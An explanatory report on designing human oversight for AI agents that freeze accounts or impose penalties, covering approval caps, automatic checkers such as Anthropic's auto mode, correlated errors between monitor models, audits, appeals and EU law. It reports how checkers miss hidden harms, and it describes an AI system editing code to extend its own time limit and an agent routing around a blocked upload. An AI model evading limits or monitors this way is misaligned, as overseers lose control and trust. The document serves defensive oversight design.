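For the fraud agent, a cap of 40 freezes an hour means that a fault can affect at most 40 customers in the first hour. This cap would not have helped the cleaner whose account the agent froze every Friday, so the company also needs a limit on freezes per customer. The hourly cap can also leave victims unprotected during a real wave of fraud, because the agent might use all 40 freezes on doubtful cases and have none left for clear thefts later in the hour. The company could reserve half of the freezes for cases with strong evidence.

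### Forbidden actions

Some actions are so harmful that the agent should never take them, even with a user's permission. Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic check for its coding agent, has a category of "hard denies" that includes sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

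A prohibition saves the agent from weighing each case, but it has to cover every way of causing the same harm. A ban on closing accounts would still let the fraud agent set a transfer limit of zero. A safer rule forbids the result, so that no combination of actions may leave a customer unable to make payments for more than 24 hours unless a person has decided it. The account system can check this from its own records.

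### Two-person approval

For the most serious actions, a company can require two people to approve separately. Suppose one reviewer wrongly approves 10% of bad closures and another wrongly approves 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve only 0.5% of bad closures (0.10 × 0.05). If the more careful reviewer makes mistakes only in cases where the other does too, both approve 5%, the same as if the more careful reviewer had worked alone.

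Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use these figures for two AI models, but the formula also works for people:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the two reviewers would both approve about 2.5% of bad closures, five times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

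Two reviewers who read the same summary from the agent are likely to make the same mistakes. The company should therefore give at least one of them the original records and hide each reviewer's decision from the other. A second approval doubles the staff time, so it makes sense for closures but not for short freezes.

### Referral by stakes and uncertainty

Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent refers a case to a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the amount it may spend alone. Any one of these is enough, so an agent that is 99% sure that an account belongs to a thief must still refer the decision to close it if closure is irreversible.

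Confidence is the least reliable of the three conditions, because an agent may be confident even when it is wrong. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on neat ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from messy material. If an agent overlooks the rent payment in a long transaction history, the rent cannot prompt it to refer the case. The company should therefore base most referrals on facts that ordinary software can check, such as the balance, incoming wages and the number of earlier freezes.

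A referral also has to reach someone who can act on it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* proposes a shared service that determines when to involve a person, whom to involve, what that person must decide and how to contact them. If rent is due at midnight, an e-mail sent at 11 p.m. to a manager who has gone home goes out before the deadline, but the manager may not see it in time.

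### Holding one action while other work continues

An agent that needs approval for one closure does not have to stop work on every other account. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how a system can hold a single action:

1. The system saves the complete request, including the account and the exact action.
2. It sends the request to the reviewer and tells the agent how long the wait may be.
3. The agent moves on to other tasks.
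4. If the reviewer approves, the system carries out the saved request exactly as it stood. If not, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons.

An agent's permissions may change while it waits for approval. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's permissions again after a reviewer approves an action. For example, if the head of the fraud team decides at 11 a.m. to withdraw the agent's permission to close student accounts, a reviewer's approval at noon has no effect. If the organisation has set a deadline for approval, the system treats no answer by then as a refusal.

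That check covers permissions but does not catch changes in the facts. A customer may have sent proof of identity at 11:30, while the saved request still lists the account as unverified. The company should cancel a request whenever new evidence enters the file. It must also hold any work that depends on the decision, or the agent may tell a customer that the account is closed before the reviewer has decided.

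### Stopping conditions

*enclawed* (2026), a set of security controls for AI assistants, has separate commands for pausing an agent, which an operator can undo, and stopping it, which is final. Another command stops every agent at once. Pending approval requests lapse when an agent stops, so a reviewer who clicks "approve" afterwards can't trigger the action.

Software can also trigger the stop, for example when the agent makes too many freezes in an hour or reviewers reverse an unusual share of them. These conditions work well against sudden faults like the one at Knight Capital, but they are poor at catching a slow error, such as one wrong freeze a day among customers of the same small bank. Stopping the agent leaves its earlier freezes in place, so each freeze needs an expiry date that does not depend on the agent.

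### Automatic checks: Anthropic's auto mode

Permissions and caps follow fixed rules, but an automatic check can also judge whether an action fits what the user wanted. Anthropic's auto mode is a well-documented example. By November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Exceptions include a configuration for US health data.

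Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without review by a second AI model. That model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the material the agent has read, which could contain hidden instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

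The checker compares each action with more than twenty rules, such as those against destroying data or weakening security, and then determines whether the user authorised it. A request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same program) does not authorise the agent to delete all the branches on a shared server.

The check has two stages. The first quickly gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more slowly about whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger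 but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval. If no one is available, it ends the process. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

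### Results in real use and in an outside test

Anthropic assessed auto mode in practice by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more, as with deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of sessions with manual approval.

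The comparison was not randomised, so users who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or worked on less risky projects. It also covered only flagged sessions, which could distort the result. If 63 sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Still, the result is in the same direction as Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, and the gap appeared at every level of severity. This makes it reasonable evidence that auto mode does no worse than typical manual approval, but weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

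Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, found that such a check often misses harm hidden inside a program. They built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking program that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, because the checker could not tell from the command what the program would do. When Wu and colleagues first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed the checker what had changed, the harmful share fell to 6.9%. The check blocked only 2% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless program.

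Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the checker, so these are not the results Anthropic's own version would achieve. They were also testing their own invention. But both cases used the same agent and checker, so the comparison is strong evidence that seeing the effects of an action helps. A fraud team could similarly try each freeze on a copy of the account to see which payments would fail. A trial run does not help with actions that have effects outside the system, such as a letter to a customer's employer.

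Auto mode also cannot replace narrow permissions. In Sharma and colleagues' test, it left about 30% of the weighted unneeded actions open, not much better than permissions that name only the tools. But it blocked at most 2.5% of the legitimate actions tested, fewer than any of the stricter systems. The two methods complement each other because permissions limit what the agent can reach and auto mode checks what it does there.

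### When one model checks another

If the agent and the checker share a blind spot, both accept the same mistake and nobody gets an alert. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

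Gorbett and colleagues found that buying the checker from a different company helps less than one would expect. Models from different families made somewhat less similar errors, but pairing them hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. Each model's accuracy also mattered, and a less accurate checker can cancel out the benefit of using a different family. The models in the study judged fixed statements, so the size of the effect may differ when models judge agents' actions.

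A company should choose a checker based on how accurate it is on the company's own cases, and give it evidence that the agent did not select. Ordinary code, rather than a model, should handle anything it can count or compare. For example, a timer can end a freeze after 24 hours even if a language model has misread a bank statement.

### A design for an agent that suspends accounts

Suppose a payment company has six reviewers on duty for eight hours every day and a manager on call at night. The limits below are examples, and the company would have to adjust them to its own customers.

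| Action | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read payments, logins and complaints | The agent | Only for accounts in an open case |
| Hold one outgoing transfer | The agent | One hour, once per transfer |
| Freeze an account | The agent, with two independent signs of theft | 24 hours; regular bills still go out |
| Freeze an account that receives wages, a pension or benefits, or that holds over $10,000 | One reviewer | 24 hours; regular bills still go out |
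| Freeze an account for the third time in a month, or extend a freeze | One reviewer | 72 hours; $500 stays available |
| Close an account | Two reviewers, separately | Only after the customer has had a chance to reply |
| Contact an employer, report a customer to other banks, or change these limits | Staff only | The agent has no access to these functions |

Regular bills are payments to anyone the account has paid every month for at least three months. A thief with a nine-day-old account has no such payees, so this exception is of little use for moving stolen money.

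The daily cap on freezes and other referrals depends on how much the reviewers can read. If six reviewers work eight hours a day and spend 80% of that time on cases, they have 38.4 hours for reviews. Twenty closures take 20 of those hours, because two reviewers spend half an hour each on every closure. The remaining 18.4 hours are enough for 184 six-minute reviews, so the agent may make at most 180 freezes and other referrals a day. This cap ensures that every freeze is reviewed before it expires.

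Before the agent freezes an account, ordinary software tests the freeze on a copy of the account and blocks it if a regular bill would fail. A second model reads the original records, without the agent's summary, and checks that the two signs of theft are independent. Two complaints from the same sender count as one. After three blocks in a row, the agent must pass the case to a reviewer.

Any of the following stops the agent from making new freezes:

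- It has frozen 40 accounts within an hour.
- Reviewers have lifted 20 of its last 50 freezes. If they normally lift 10, chance alone would produce this in only about one batch in 1,000.
- The account system fails to confirm a freeze, or the log stops recording.
- A reviewer presses the stop button, which requires no one's permission.

After the agent is stopped, existing freezes expire on schedule, requests for closure lapse, and only a manager can restart it. Theft will continue in the meantime, so a simple rule outside the agent still holds large transfers to new payees for an hour.

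These limits would protect the teacher who collects money for a school trip fairly well. Fourteen payments from strangers are one sign of theft, but the teacher logs in from the usual phone and nobody has complained, so the agent can't freeze the account and the rent goes out at midnight. The nine-day-old account also receives fourteen payments, but two of the senders have complained and its phone appears in an earlier fraud case. The agent freezes this account within seconds and proposes closing it. While that request waits for two reviewers, the agent continues with other accounts.

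Now suppose a faulty update labels a popular phone model as one that thieves use. Thousands of honest customers suddenly show one sign of theft, and some of them also show another. The agent freezes 40 accounts, reaches its cap and stops. The manager sees that all 40 customers have the same phone, lifts the freezes and has the label corrected. Because of the cap, 40 customers lose the use of their accounts for about an hour, instead of thousands for a day.

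The design will miss some thieves, such as those who show only one sign or who wait for a freeze to expire. It may also treat one group of honest customers badly without reaching a limit. The head of the fraud team should therefore compare freezes across customer types every month and change the rules if, for example, students make up a tenth of customers but half of the wrong freezes.

Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated cases before the agent goes live. The company could run the whole design on last month's accounts without freezing any of them. It would count how many of the customers its analysts had cleared would have lost access to their money, and how many known thieves would have kept access to theirs.

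## Notice, appeal, reversal and audit after the action

A trial run on last month's accounts won't reveal every mistake, so a payment company will close some accounts wrongly once its fraud agent goes live. Later review can protect these customers if the company tells them what it did and why, keeps a record that someone else can check, and gives the case to a reviewer who did not make the first decision and has the authority to reverse it.

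### What a review needs

Suppose the company closes the account of a student who was collecting money for a group holiday. A notice that reads "You broke our terms" gives the student no specific claim to answer. If the notice instead reads "Fourteen people sent you money on 3 March, and you passed it on within an hour", the student can explain the payments by sending in the booking for fourteen beds.

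Detailed notices could teach thieves how to avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep the agent's thresholds secret. But listing the payments that went through the account gives little away, because a thief already knows about them. The European Commission explains that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give clear and specific reasons when they remove content or restrict an account. The notice must also reach the account holder, and a message inside the app won't reach someone who can no longer log in.

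The record should preserve the payments, logins and complaints as they stood when the agent acted, along with the model version and the limits in force that day. Otherwise, someone who reviews a March decision in June will judge it using June's data instead of the data the agent had.

Independence is hard inside one company, where the second reviewer may have the same manager and target as the first. The DSA therefore lets users take a dispute with a platform to an outside body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies, all free to users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses, so a body does not lose its fee by ruling for the user. But Sullivan and colleagues warn that the fees encourage quantity over quality, and call for research into the effect.

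These outside bodies also can't undo a decision, because their rulings don't bind the platform. AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, criticised platforms, especially YouTube, for a lack of cooperation. A company's own reviewers can also lack the power to undo a decision fully. If a reviewer can reopen the student's account but can't withdraw the report the company sent to other banks, the student may still be unable to open an account anywhere else. Reviewers also need a way to stop a faulty method. Australian tribunal members cancelled individual Robodebt debts but had no way to stop the method that produced them.

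### Where people drop out of an appeal

An appeal has several steps, and some people drop out at each. The numbers below are invented to show how moderate losses add up.

| Step | Wrongly closed accounts still in the process |
|---|---|
| The company closes the account by mistake | 1,000 |
| The customer receives and reads the notice | 800 |
| The customer decides that an appeal is worth the trouble | 480 |
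| The customer finds the form and completes it | 336 |
| The customer sends relevant evidence before the deadline | 269 |
| The reviewer recognises the mistake | 215 |
| The company restores the account and corrects its reports to others | 194 |

No step loses more than 40% of the people who reach it, yet fewer than one in five customers get back what they lost.

The largest loss in this example comes from people who decide not to appeal. Someone with a second account and only $20 in the closed one may not think it worth the effort. A driver who would lose half a day's pay contesting a $60 fine may pay it even if the camera was wrong. Others may lack evidence. The student has a booking, but a cleaner paid by fourteen households may have no contract with any of them. People who have little time or paperwork, or who read the language poorly, are therefore likely to drop out more often.

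A badly designed form makes people give up too. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content. If 5% of people gave up at each click, 90% would get through two clicks but only 36% through 20. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's commitments binding, and Meta has four months to bring the tool within two clicks. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the commitments also cover Meta's system for complaints about its own decisions.

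However, an easier form fixes only one step. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and lists unjustified account bans among the remaining problems.

### How often appeals succeed

Online platforms provide the largest set of recent figures. In February 2026, the European Commission published totals for the DSA's first two years and results from the outside bodies. The totals in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* come from the reports of very large platforms that disclosed complaint outcomes. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers Tumblr, a smaller platform that the company owns.

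| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, including partial reversals |
| Tumblr | First half of 2025 | 6,215, without duplicates | 52%, including changes to earlier reports |
| Outside bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |

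*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) notes that the 30% amounts to nearly 50 million decisions. These totals mix account bans with removed posts, and automatic decisions with human ones, so they do not give an error rate for automatic bans. The rate also depends on what a platform counts. Tumblr's own figure is 43% because it includes duplicate appeals in the total.

Still, the figures are strong evidence that reviewing decisions is worthwhile. Platforms reported reversing millions of their own decisions, a number they had little reason to exaggerate. Outside reviewers overturned the platform's decision in more than half of the cases they closed, although users who go to an outside body probably have stronger cases than average. Glismann (May 2026) reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that Appeals Centre Europe had found platforms wrong in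 more than 1,700 cases and had criticised recurring problems.

Very few disputes get that far. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. The platforms in Maynard's total decided about a thousand times as many complaints in six months. The centre is one of eleven bodies, but the others would have to receive vastly more disputes than it does to close that gap.

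### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

A low appeal rate does not prove that customers accept the agent's decisions, though a manager may read it that way. Two hypothetical companies, both with reviewers who decide every appeal correctly, show why.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Accounts closed wrongly | 100 | 2,000 |
| Appeals from wrongly closed customers | 80 | 80 |
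| Appeals from other customers | 120 | 120 |
| Appeal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong closures that remain | 20 | 1,920 |

Suppose Company A sends clear notices and has a short appeal form, so most customers whose accounts it wrongly closes appeal. At Company B, most such customers never find the form. Company B could wrongly close many more accounts and still receive the same number of appeals, so the number of appeals alone doesn't show which company makes more mistakes.

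An auditor who checked only the contested closures would find 40% of them wrong at each company, which is forty times the true error rate at Company A and twice that at Company B. The auditor would also see mainly the mistakes that affect people who know how to complain. A random sample of 300 closures from each company, by contrast, would contain about three wrong ones at Company A and about 60 at Company B.

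Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, most of them from its MiDAS software, and reversed about 70%.

Appeals also reveal little about accounts that an agent wrongly cleared, since a thief whose account stays open has no reason to complain. Platforms are unusual because people who report a post can contest a decision to leave it up. EconoTimes reports that Appeals Centre Europe decided more than 1,000 such cases about suspected scams and found that 86% of the posts broke the platform's rules. A fraud team should therefore audit some of the accounts its agent cleared as well as those it closed.

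### How many cases to audit

In a random audit, every penalty has the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained. If 1% of penalties are wrong, a randomly chosen one is correct with a probability of 0.99, and *n* of them are all correct with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong penalty, the auditor needs this probability to fall to 5% or less:

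(1 − error rate)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Share of penalties that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs a random sample whose size is three divided by the error rate. Rare errors can still matter, because an agency that issues a million fines a year at an error rate of 0.1% wrongly fines 1,000 people.

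The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 598 cases instead of 299. Auditors should therefore work from the original records and, where possible, decide each case before they learn what the agent did.

Measuring how common errors are takes a larger sample than finding one error. If an auditor finds one wrong penalty among 299, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%. With 20 wrong penalties among 2,000, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.5%. An overall sample can also miss a problem that affects a small group. If 2% of penalised customers are pensioners, a sample of 299 will include only about six, so the company should draw a separate sample of pensioners.

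### Why agents' records are hard to audit

Each sampled case takes time to read. In Passi and Singh's example about presidents' birthplaces, five agents produced a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words. If a log of that length takes half an hour to read, an audit of 299 cases takes about 150 hours, and an audit of 2,995 cases takes about 1,500 hours, or most of a year's work for one person.

Even a patient auditor may not learn why the agents acted as they did. According to Passi and Singh, users often cannot work out why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy halfway, or why other agents treated one agent's answer as authoritative. The relevant information is scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and the agent's own explanation is not a reliable substitute for it.

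Auditors who check only results will miss some failures. In Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group and still got an acceptable answer by luck. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Enforcement agents could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose an agent closes a thief's account because other thieves live in the same building. The closure is correct, so an auditor who checks only the outcome approves it. The next month, the agent closes an innocent neighbour's account for the same reason. To find the faulty method earlier, the auditor could rerun the first case with a different address. If the agent then leaves the account open, the auditor knows that the address determined the original decision.

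Agents may also change the conditions they work under. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments took longer than allowed, it tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. A report of the final results would not have revealed this. The account system should therefore log every attempt to change a limit, including failed ones, in a place the agent cannot edit.

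For ordinary cases, an auditor may need only one page, if software outside the agent compiles it. It would list the action, the rule behind it, the facts that met the rule and links to the originals. The auditor would open the full log only for doubtful cases and for a few that look sound. If a supplier runs the agent, the company needs a contract that gives it access to those logs. Passi and Singh recommend such audit rights, along with independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures.

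### Loosening oversight in stages: the Utah pilot

Audit results can justify giving an agent more freedom. Medicine provides a current example of how to do this in steps. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, based on the company's own account:

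| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

ABC News describes a 10% sample each month in the third stage, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples.

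The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients provide limited evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the audit formula. With 500 patients and no such event, that limit falls to 0.6%.

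The treatment's low risk is therefore much of the justification for the second stage. The system can choose only from approved treatments, does not prescribe pills and does not treat severe acne. Patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so a physician may hear of a bad reaction soon. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, so the company has a financial reason not to loosen oversight too early.

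Agreement is also easy to overstate. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first did not approve the renewal and asked for more information, and the share of renewals that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97%. Nobody reviewed the approved renewals a second time, so the second review could only raise the figure. A pilot with a 95% threshold would pass only on the second figure. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

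Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, which suggests that the state doesn't move it through the stages on a fixed schedule. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but said the office needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. A third Utah pilot, by Legion Health, must meet a stricter condition of more than 98% agreement on the first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

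In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose a general rule they call justified delegation. An organisation should widen an agent's powers only where evidence shows that the agent's authority is limited, that people or software detect its failures, and that the system can recover from them safely. They present it as a guideline rather than a tested law.

A fraud team that wants to move from approving each short freeze to reviewing freezes afterwards could apply the rule as follows:

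- Reviewers judge 300 proposed freezes from the original records, without seeing the agent's recommendation, and find no more wrong freezes than a limit set beforehand.
- They also catch most of the errors that a manager has planted among the cases, which shows that they are reading them.
- Separate samples of students, pensioners and other small groups show no higher error rate.
- In a test, staff can lift a freeze and correct its effects before the customer misses a payment.

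Before moving from full review to samples, the team should calculate how long errors could go unnoticed. Suppose the agent freezes 1,000 accounts a month, 1% of them wrongly, and a reviewer reads a random 10%. The reviewer has a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first month (0.99¹⁰⁰). It takes about three months to reach a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then the agent will have wrongly frozen about 30 accounts. If that is too many, the sample must be larger. The team should also return to full review if reviewers find too many errors, or if the supplier replaces the model, since the earlier results were for a different system.

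### Harm that reversal cannot repair

Zhu and Cai argue that people whom an agent affects without having asked for its help need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy. This includes people subject to enforcement, who can't opt out the way an acne patient can stop using a cream. Even good channels can't undo some harms. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail because of a false facial recognition match before a judge dismissed the charges. Michigan refunded millions of dollars to people it had wrongly accused of fraud, but a refund does not restore a home lost in the meantime.

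Audits also come too late for such cases. If 1% of arrests based on face matches were wrong, the 299 arrests an auditor needs to examine would include about three innocent people. They would already have been in custody, though the audit might prevent later wrongful arrests.

An agency can decide whether an action needs human approval beforehand by asking how much a successful appeal would restore. An appeal against a $60 speeding fine can restore nearly everything, so an automatic fine with a later appeal is acceptable. An appeal against an arrest, an eviction or the removal of a child can restore very little. For some penalties, the answer depends on who receives them. A month without benefits may be an inconvenience to someone with savings, but someone without savings may lose their home before the appeal is over.

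Agencies can make some of these harms reversible by postponing them. For example, software could send a benefits claimant a demand for repayment, but the agency would collect nothing until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over. Some people who owe money will spend it or move away during the delay, but an old debt is usually easier to recover than a lost home.

An arrest has no comparable trial period, so a person has to approve it beforehand, after looking for evidence that the software did not supply.

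## Legal duties of oversight and who answers for errors

Many laws now require a person to check what software proposes, but they differ on what that person has to do. Suppose an AI agent at a benefits agency compares a claimant's reports with wage records, concludes that the claimant hid earnings, and recommends a penalty of €600. An official opens the case and clicks "confirm" ten seconds later, which is long enough to read 40 words at 240 words a minute. The agency's location determines whether that click counts as human involvement and what follows if it doesn't.

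### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its oversight duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops the system, and requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

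- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 sets no minimum review time per case and no required rate for catching errors. Its provision on automation bias relies on awareness, which does not remove the bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers received a warning about discrimination, but the biased model still affected their choices.

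Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act covers older systems only after a significant change in their design, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

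The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who receives public benefits, so it probably covers the agent in the example. It may not cover a tax authority's agent, because a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, states that AI for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A tax agent could therefore recommend the same €600 penalty, and an official could confirm it in the same ten seconds, without Article 14 applying. The entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a payment company's fraud agent may also fall outside Article 14.

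An agency cannot take its system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission explains in the draft guidelines that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The agency also cannot split the agent into one module that collects wage records and another that recommends penalties, and claim that the first only does preparatory work. The Commission treats linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and it explicitly applies this to agents. The guidelines are not binding, but they partly fill a gap that Nannini and colleagues described in April 2026, when the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents.

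### What the agency itself has to do

The agency in the example is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legal scholars disagree about how much more it must do.

Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but Gardhouse and colleagues find nothing that clearly obliges deployers to carry them out. They describe the deployer's duty to monitor the system and suspend it when a risk appears as passive observation. Baum and colleagues point to another part of Article 26, which requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. They think this requirement could extend to setting an agent's limits in advance and inspecting the results.

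The difference would matter in a dispute over the ten-second click. If the provider's instructions require officials to open the original payslips before they confirm a penalty, the agency would struggle to defend a practice that leaves no time for it. If the instructions only recommend "appropriate human review", the claimant has little to rely on under Gardhouse and colleagues' reading. Providers can therefore strongly influence how strict the duty becomes, and they may prefer vague instructions that make a product easier to sell.

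Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. With agents, this is not always possible. A rollback, for example, needs a safe earlier state to return to, and none exists once the agent has told an employer that the claimant is a fraudster.

Baum and colleagues reply that limits and referral conditions set beforehand can satisfy Article 14, because they determine when a person steps in. This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it, and Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use. Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view of high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, concluding that such agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

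### Two people for a face match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a collection of photographs. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule that two people must confirm a match has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to someone being detained. Police may therefore need only one person to confirm a match before arresting a suspected thief, even though a shop may need two before turning the same person away.

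Where the rule does apply, it need not slow anyone down much. The recital that explains it (artificialintelligenceact.eu) suggests that recording the two verifications automatically in the system's logs may be enough. Such a log would show that two people clicked, but not whether either looked for the kind of outside evidence that would have cleared Angela Lipps.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

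Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that protects the person's rights, or based on the person's explicit consent.

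The EU's data protection authorities state in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, such as by having an employee click to approve every decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

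In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. It reasoned in three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term and can include the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing alone.
3. The score affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

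The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The woman would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

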